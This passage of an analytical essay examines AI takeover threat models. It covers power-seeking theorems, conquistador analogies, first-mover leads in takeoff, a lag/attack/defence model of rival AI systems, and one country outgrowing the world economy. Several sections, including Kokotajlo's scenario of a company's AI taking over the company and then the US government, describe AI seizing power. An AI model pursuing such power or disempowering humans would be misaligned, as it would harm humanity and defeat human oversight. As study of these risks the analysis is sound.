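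The fourth premise seems the hardest to defend. States already have armies, and companies own the power stations and data centers that an AI system runs on. Rivals may also have AI that is nearly as good. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the economic writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the race between the United States and China may depend less on who first builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

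Political will can also offset superior technology. In most wars, a government commits only a fraction of its resources to a particular aim and may stop when the aim no longer seems worth fighting for. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. The Taliban had more at stake and could outlast an opponent that would not commit all its resources.

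An AI system might not have the same limits. Using machines instead of soldiers makes a war easier to continue, and a system that ruled for itself would have no voters to satisfy. The Afghan case also shows how little a weaker side may win. The Taliban regained Afghanistan but gained no power over the US government. Equally determined humans might keep a region that a superintelligence did not much want, while it decided what happened everywhere else.

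### Whether a capable agent would try

None of the four premises is about motives. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examines mathematical attempts to prove that AI agents would seek power. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The worry about AI takeover depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

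Thorstad finds that the theorems mostly establish something weaker. Some show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and shows that an agent will drain resources from regions it does not care about. This is believable, but the agent threatens humans only if it does not care about the region where they live, or cares more about another.

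Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem. The arguments assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but the models of those agents are so simple that they leave little room for reasons not to. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. However, a system can reproduce a judgment without acting on it, and Thorstad leaves open whether a superintelligence would be motivated by what it understood.

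His criticisms show only that an intelligent agent might not want power, not that intelligence fails to bring it. That would be more reassuring if there were only going to be one such agent. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1 percent chance of wanting to take over, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 percent. But systems trained in similar ways would not be independent, and any that tried to take over would have to deal with the others. People who want power could also order obedient AI to pursue it for them.

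### Three Iberian conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts that small forces have occasionally conquered large regions without an overwhelming technological lead. He was responding to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. An uprising drove him out of the city in 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and won. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.

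Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited himself to a meeting with the emperor, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque had fewer advantages than Pizarro. Between 1506 and 1513 he captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

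Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, despite knowing the country far better. He tentatively suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of similar conquests. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for over a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

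The cases are good evidence against a strong version of the view that numbers protect the weaker side. They also show how much a small force can do with local allies. At most about one in 80 attackers at Tenochtitlán in 1521 was Spanish. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise look like a war between two groups of humans, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers gradually become its real rulers.

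Disease makes the American cases harder to interpret. A plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and he had already seized the emperor when it arrived. Neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, but he was capturing ports and did not have to govern the empires behind them. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading several history books did not change his overall opinion.

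Another problem is that Kokotajlo's cases are conquests that succeeded, while similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated on the coast, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513. The technological gap in the Americas may also have been wider than Kokotajlo allows, since steel armour, horses and gunpowder were all new to the defenders. Japan faced a large gap in the 1850s but had time to copy Western industry and weapons, and escaped conquest.

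The conquests have a more basic weakness as a test of the first premise, because they can be explained without supposing that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs. If experience gave the Spanish their advantage, an AI system would need a substitute for it, since no AI system has ever conquered anything. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might be that substitute. It may be, particularly for a system trained on the written history of earlier conquests, but these three cases cannot show that it would be.

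### Humans and other animals

Gorillas are much stronger than humans but far less intelligent, and their survival now depends mostly on human decisions about forests and hunting. Neither their strength nor any other asset offsets this disadvantage. The comparison suggests that if a superintelligence were as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above gorillas, armies and property might give humans little power.

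But large brains alone did not make humans dominant. For most of the time that people like us have existed, they were few and had little effect on the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute humans' later dominance to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they reject the idea that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. This history supports their view that power depends on technology. It also supports their opponents, because other animals had the same hundreds of thousands of years and built nothing comparable. A certain level of intelligence seems to have been necessary for the technology. An AI system would not have to repeat humans' long delay in developing it, since the system would start with most of what humans have written down.

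Human dominance over animals is also incomplete. People eradicated smallpox but have not eliminated rats or mosquitoes, which reproduce quickly and live where people do. These species have no say in human affairs, so they are at best an example of how a weaker competitor might survive without sharing power.

The largest difference is that gorillas did not build humans. They could not inspect the first human brains, decide how to train them, keep them away from tools or use some humans to watch the others. People can attempt all of this with AI while it still depends on their computers and power stations. People can also understand that they may be creating a competitor, which no other animal could do.

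## Whether the first superintelligence would win

According to the first-mover argument, the first superintelligence would prevent better systems from arriving later and overtaking it. The first system to reach a given level keeps improving while its rivals catch up to that level, so its lead in time becomes a lead in capability. If that lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, the system can stop its rivals before they catch up. If it doesn't, and power goes to the most capable actor, the order in which superintelligences appear might not matter, because a better system could still overtake an earlier one.

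The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every *d* months and two projects follow the same path *L* months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A six-month lead gives a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrative. To win, the leader must also be able to turn its lead into control, and its rivals must be unable to close the gap by copying.

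### Takeoff speed and historical lags

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival technology projects. He gives approximate gaps for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
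| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible in what he calls a moderate takeoff, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his book, describes as lasting months or years.

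Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, and both countries had large budgets and active spies. Earlier gaps were much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years. Cryptography may be more like AI software, because a new method needs no factory. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. But those academics did not know they were in a race, whereas AI companies watch each other closely.

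Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still be far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the other. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

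Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. In one illustration, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and the difficulty falls in proportion as capability rises. Solving his equation gives the system's capability *t* months after the crossover, as a multiple of its capability at that point:

2^(*t*/18) / (2 − 2^(*t*/18)).

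A project with a three-month lead on this curve is only 12 percent more capable than its rival when it reaches the crossover. After 17 months it is about four times as capable, and after 17.9 months about 33 times. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, which is impossible, and Bostrom expects physical limits to apply before then. A lead can therefore look unimportant for more than a year and then become very large within weeks, but only if improvement keeps getting easier. If the difficulty stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is exponential and the leader's proportional advantage stays the same.

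The start of this story also has a problem. Katja Grace pointed out in her reading group that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Christiano argued there that a small group with a technological advantage will usually still do research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

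Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes how, in a fast takeoff, a country could be six months behind its rival one night and find the next morning that the rival had fusion power and starships. The article questions whether this could happen with current methods, because computing power often limits progress. A system that thinks of a better design still has to wait for the chips to train it.

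It also matters how easily others can copy the leader. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream but loses the shelter after falling too far behind. A follower may similarly lose the ability to copy the leader, whose methods may eventually depend on tools or knowledge that its rivals lack. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he adds that even a freely published idea takes time and effort to use, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly. One member of Grace's group asked why a government that had stolen a project's code could not simply run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, or that the government might take a while to admit that its own approach was worse. Neither obstacle seems likely to last for years.

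### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

Christiano expects AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, spread across many projects but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this for the sake of argument but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

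He began by scoring imaginary wars between different years with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point advantage means roughly a 90 percent chance of winning, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the entire world of 1910. He also noted that the best war fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He concluded that at several points in the last 300 years, a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world.

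If progress is *s* times faster, a lead of 30/*s* years is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the normal pace. That is three years if progress is ten times faster, as in the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, and under four months if it is a hundred times faster. Leads of a few months to three years are fairly common in technology, so the leader would only need to keep an ordinary lead for a few years.

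No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo blamed leaks. England passed laws to keep its new machines from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. He thought an AI project would leak less because it would involve fewer people than a national economy and have to keep its secrets for a much shorter time. Research might become 100 times faster, but employees would not gossip or defect 100 times as often. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

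A project can also make money by selling its discoveries, but this makes them easier to copy. Kokotajlo thought funding from investors or governments might remove the pressure to sell, noting that the AI company DeepMind was losing its parent around a billion dollars a year. The leader would then have every public discovery as well as its own secrets, so it could stay ahead of each rival without innovating faster than all of them combined.

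Other projects might respond by pooling their research and excluding the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they could do so easily, since he thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a decisive strategic advantage. This preserves the claim that one project would gain such an advantage, but a coalition of most of the world's researchers is very different from a single company taking control.

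He also overestimates how much the lead would be worth. In his scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he says would be worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the speed of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that speed, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of this range reaches the 30 years he considers sufficient.

### The flaw in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument after finding a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

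Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If everyone then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can match those 300 in under four months. The speedup also cuts the lead needed for world domination from 30 years to 3, but the leader still has only a tenth of that. To remain three years ahead, it would have to accumulate 3,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

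If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader's lead in time would not shrink. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

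The leader's private share of progress matters more than the overall speed. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he offers no calculation for that figure. The private share is still worth measuring, because a company could increase it by ceasing to publish and using its best models only internally, even if the overall speed of AI progress stayed the same.

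The leader still benefits if leaks speed up less than research does. Kokotajlo now considers this effect real but is unsure that it outweighs the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thinks a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past. One reader added that discoveries come in bursts as researchers open up new areas and find the easy results first. A project might then be far ahead in one important ability but level with its rivals in others.

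Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how a leader might win. Christiano had told him that a major state could plausibly get far enough ahead to win a war, but that he doubted smaller organisations such as companies could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first. Taking over the government this way might require a shorter lead than winning a war.

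### The lag, attack and defence model

A six-month lead helps little if disabling a rival takes a year. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this comparison explicitly in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page names a journal for another of their joint papers but not for this one.

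In the basic model, two AI systems want power and one starts its takeoff before the other. Four lengths of time describe the contest:

- Takeoff time *T* runs from a system's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. Both systems take equally long.
- Lag *L* is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time *A* is how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
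- Defence time *D* is how long it needs to prepare a defence.

An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. The leader can strike at time *T* + *A*. The laggard, which starts later, is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time cancels out, so a ten-year takeoff is as dangerous for the laggard as a ten-day one if the other three times are the same. Unlike Bostrom, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the shape of the takeoff does not affect the result either.

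This is correct within the model, but the other times would probably not stay the same. A system that emerges from takeoff with more intelligence or computing power should attack and defend faster. In one of their examples, *A* = 100, *D* = 50 and *L* = 51, so the leader wins because 100 is less than 101. If scarce resources made both attack and defence take 50 percent longer, *A* would be 150 and *D* would be 75, and the laggard would survive because 150 is more than 126. By the same reasoning, making both systems faster helps the leader if the lag does not change. But Kokotajlo's correction implies that the lag may also shrink when everyone speeds up. If all three times shrink in the same proportion, the outcome is unchanged.

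Nobody knows how long the lag, attack and defence would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. The three times, if all different, have six possible orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine somebody who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Does the leader win? | Probability |
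|---|---|---|
| *L* > *A* > *D* | Yes | 0.70 |
| *L* > *D* > *A* | Yes | 0.20 |
| *D* > *A* > *L* | Yes | 0.01 |
| *D* > *L* > *A* | Yes | 0.01 |
| *A* > *L* > *D* | Perhaps | 0.04 |
| *A* > *D* > *L* | Perhaps | 0.04 |

The leader is certain to win if the attack takes less time than the lag or less time than the defence. The probabilities in the four "yes" rows add up to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92. The leader's chance of winning is at least this high, because an attack that takes longer than each of them may still take less time than the two combined. These probabilities are illustrative and not a forecast.

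A more precise method is to model each of the three times with a normal distribution. The leader wins when *D* + *L* − *A* is positive. The mean of this quantity is the mean of *D* plus the mean of *L* minus the mean of *A*. If the three times are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances.

In the first case, the lag has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the defence a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of *D* + *L* − *A* is 3 + 60 − 6 = 57, and its standard deviation is √(1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader wins with a probability of almost exactly 1.

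In the second case, the lag is 15 and the attack time is 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence is unchanged. The mean is 3 + 15 − 30 = −12 and the standard deviation is √(1 + 9 + 9) ≈ 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's probability of winning is about 0.003.

These extreme results depend on very small standard deviations, but nobody could predict to within a few days how long an unprecedented attack would take. If each standard deviation is half the corresponding mean, the leader's chance hardly changes in the first case, at about 0.97, but rises from nearly zero to about 0.24 in the second.

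### Whether attack is easier than defence

The comparison between *A* and *D* is an example of the offence-defence balance, the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely mainly on cybersecurity research, where they think attackers have the advantage when investment is low. If each side has time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker can still get in.

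More investment can reverse this. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find a random share *s* of them. On average, the attacker knows 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*) flaws that the defender has not found. That number is about one at *s* = 0.01, rises to 25 at *s* = 0.5, and falls back to about one at *s* = 0.99. Better AI could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders repair the flaws they find.

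In 2026, AI found software flaws faster than maintainers fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Slow repair favours the attacker, but most of those maintainers are people with other work to do, and a superintelligent defender could presumably repair its own code much faster. Its developers could also give it a head start by repairing its systems before takeoff, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend.

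### Deciding whether to attack

In the basic model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system choose the action with the highest expected value. Let *V* be the value of winning, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of not attacking. A leader that expects to win with probability *p* attacks if

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

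If winning is worth *V* = 100, waiting *N* = 20 and failing *F* = 10, the leader needs about an 11 percent chance of success to justify an attempt. If failure brings ruinous retaliation, so that *F* = −400, it needs a chance above 84 percent. If failure is no worse than waiting, any chance is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most systems to value winning far more than coexistence, and they expect the laggard to defend itself if it has some hope of finishing in time. They suggest building systems that value the distant future less, so that sole control would be worth little more to them than sharing power.

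The laggard could also attack. It starts later, so it succeeds against a leader that is preparing a defence only if *A* + *L* < *D*. Attacking also risks leaving it defenceless when the leader strikes. Attack therefore looks much less attractive to the laggard than to the leader, and giving the laggard this option changes little.

Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. A system that might be behind has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear its rival's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that both considerations favour defence.

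Uncertainty about which system leads can keep two systems at peace if each expects the other to defend, but it may not help at all if each expects an attack. Suppose *A* = 30 days, *D* = 20 and *L* = 180, and each system thinks it has an even chance of being the leader. Victory is worth 100, surviving alongside a rival 60, a failed attack 10 and destruction 0. If its rival is going to defend, a system can expect (100 + 10)/2 = 55 from attacking and 60 from defending, so defending is better. If its rival is going to attack, attacking is better, because it is worth (100 + 0)/2 = 50, while defending is worth only (60 + 0)/2 = 30 since the lag is so long that the laggard's defence comes too late.

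Additional rivals make sole victory harder. The leader must divide its resources among more attacks, which slows it down, and it must overcome every opponent's defence. If each attack had an independent 92 percent chance of success, the probability of defeating all rivals would be 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66 with five rivals and about 0.43 with ten. Each system also has more potential attackers to guard against, so a defence that works against all of them becomes more valuable.

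The independence assumption could fail if all the rivals ran on the same cloud service or shared a flaw in their operating systems, because one attack might then disable them together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in AI systems with different weaknesses. They prefer having several superintelligences partly because they think this is safer for humanity, but they concede that more AI projects would make it harder for people to stop dangerous ones. Variety among the systems might also prevent developers from using the same methods to align them all.

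### Whether an attack could be decisive

The model's most questionable assumption is that a successful attack ends the contest permanently. A rival could survive a break-in to its computers by keeping copies in other countries or on disconnected machines, which somebody could restart. Finding every copy might require police or soldiers, so the attack time would have to include the time the leader needs to gain control of them. Gaining that control might well take longer than a six-month lead in reaching superintelligence.

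A defence that works forever is just as unrealistic. A more gradual model would make each side's chance of winning depend on its strength. In one common formula from the economics of conflict, a leader with resources *R* defeats a rival with resources *r* with probability

*R*ᵐ / (*R*ᵐ + *r*ᵐ),

where *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. With twice the resources, the leader wins 67 percent of the time if *m* = 1 and 97 percent of the time if *m* = 5. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again in a model of this kind. Bostrom's point about accelerating growth then returns, because the leader would do best to strike when its proportional advantage was greatest.

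They also assume that the systems cannot make a deal. This assumption needs defending, because war usually wastes resources that both sides could have kept. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational actors may still fight when they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. If the weaker system gave the leader resources in exchange for peace, the leader would grow stronger and still have a reason to attack later. The assumption seems plausible for two systems whose relative strength is changing quickly. It is less convincing if they have a lot to gain from trade, or if they can inspect each other's code well enough to verify a promise.

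If deals are possible, the recommendation to hide each system's capabilities from its rivals could backfire. It is meant to keep any leading system from being confident enough to attack, but in Fearon's account, private information is one of the main reasons negotiations fail.

None of this shows how a contest between an AI system and humans would go, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against applying the model to such a contest. Humans have no takeoff, so there is no obvious way to measure their lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a computer attack. A system could therefore defeat every other AI in the model and still have to deal with governments.

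### The leads of 2026

In late 2026 the best public models were very close. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on the 9th, scored a record 174. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points is roughly four months of progress. On 17 November, however, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

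The best models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. That lag is within the range of Bostrom's Cold War examples and much longer than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) gives narrow gaps between competitors as one reason to expect several superintelligent powers. He also expects physical limits on hardware and diminishing returns to intelligence to hold back any single leader.

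A company could be well ahead of its rivals without its public releases showing it, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Two results suggest that the private gap was also small in October. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on 16 October, with no human input, so the finding did not depend on OpenAI's publication. One shared result does not show that the two companies were equal in general, but results this close together would be a surprising coincidence if one company were years ahead.

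Bostrom's model predicts small gaps between projects before the crossover, even if one project later pulls far ahead. How much AI contributes to AI research is therefore more informative than the size of those gaps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether models choose useful experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, with a fixed coding agent carrying out the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

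At that rate, a four-month lead would make the leader about 2.5 times as efficient as its rival at choosing experiments, while an eight-day lead would make it only about 6 percent more efficient. The trend covers less than a year and one part of research, and companies still need chips to run the experiments. If the trend continues, a lead of a few months could be a large advantage, especially if the leader used its best model only for its own research.

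If the lag is only a few days, the leader gains little from being first in the attack and defence model. The condition *A* < *L* + *D* becomes almost the same as *A* < *D*, so the outcome depends mainly on whether attacking is faster than defending. The laggard might survive if its developers had prepared a defence in advance, but otherwise the leader might still win.

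## Winning by faster economic growth

A rival that can fend off every attack may still lose its power to a leader whose economy grows much faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country ahead in AI might come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and his conclusions tentative.

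### Exponential and superexponential growth

With ordinary exponential growth, economies expanding at the same rate keep their relative sizes. If American output is eight times Britain's and both double every 30 years, about the recent pace for national economies, American output will still be eight times Britain's in a century. The same would be true if both doubled every month.

In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson expects this because AI and robots would let an economy turn output into labour. More output would buy more machine workers, which would produce more output. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise the growth rate even without automated research, and that automating research too would speed up the change further. Machines that only copy themselves give fast but still exponential growth, so research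 is needed to improve them if the growth rate is to keep rising.

Davidson illustrates the effect with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*),

where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.001, blocs of 60 and 40 start by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

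| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc stays about eight years behind, but the gap in output grows, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars. The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output after about 16.7 years, so the formula must stop applying before then.

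Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. AI's effect depends on whether extra research effort outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of acceleration, since higher output also pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

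*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expresses the balance for AI research alone as a number, *r*. Progress accelerates after full automation if *r* is above 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates are uncertain and provide little evidence about factories and mines.

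The acceleration would also end at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes limits on how quickly each generation of AI can produce the next and on how capable AI can become. If growth became exponential again early on, the leader would keep the share it had reached but stop increasing it.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The largest country would win if each economy grew in isolation, but countries trade, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, then under the same equation its economy would grow from 25 to about 37 in 13 years while the rest of the world's grew from 75 to about 3,000, and the American share would fall to about 1 percent. A country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it is larger than everyone it excludes combined,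 so Davidson's threshold is half of world output. A country above the threshold could still trade, and could demand good terms because it would win even without a deal.

Davidson thinks the United States might reach the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a share of about 72 percent. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with far less than half of world output.

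A bloc might not need such a rise. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent of world output. But such a narrow majority gives little advantage. On his equation, a bloc that starts with 60 percent of world output reaches 90 percent once world output has grown about 11-fold, while one that starts with 50.5 percent needs growth of about 220-fold. This bloc would also lose its majority if Australia left.

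No country makes everything it needs, so even a fast-growing one would depend on trade. Chip production, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. Davidson therefore finds the objection unconvincing, but his reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only one-third, the country's share would fall to about 43 percent.

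### Technological diffusion

A very large economy can withstand the loss of trade, but its size does not stop others from copying its technology. Davidson finds this objection the strongest. Followers can imitate technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to build its R1 model. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph relating the model's performance to the computing power it used while answering, made similar systems easier to build.

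Blocking diffusion would put the leading country's government in conflict with its own companies. An American company that sells robots abroad keeps the profit, but the buyers learn how to make robots, which reduces America's future share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer for a time.

Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to earn the most by directing workers abroad, such as German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, and so would the robots they built. Competition among American AI companies might also leave much of the profit with the German owners.

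Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might make the effort to stop this. So might an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial nations pulled away from the rest, and sets out plans for American dominance. But those plans include exporting technology, which buyers could copy.

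AI currently spreads quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That lag would matter far more if economies doubled every month, because the leader's economy would then be 16 times the size of the follower's.

Replying to Davidson in the comments, Kokotajlo repeated that leaks would not speed up as much as research. He added that copies of the leader's products would appear only after the originals were obsolete, and that secrets would be safer once AI had replaced the employees who knew them. Davidson answered that followers would use AI too, and he saw no reason why it should speed up invention more than imitation. Kokotajlo was imagining followers with only human engineers or much weaker AI, while Davidson was imagining followers that could buy or build AI almost as good as the leader's.

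Davidson conceded that copying might be too slow if AI software improved extremely fast and the leader was six months ahead. But he expected that improvement to level off, so that followers could catch up in software while everyone was still building factories. Kokotajlo thought the leader's factories would multiply so quickly that it would already have more than half of the useful economy by then. Their disagreement depends largely on how fast robots can build more robots, and there is no direct evidence about that yet.

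### The danger of setting a precedent

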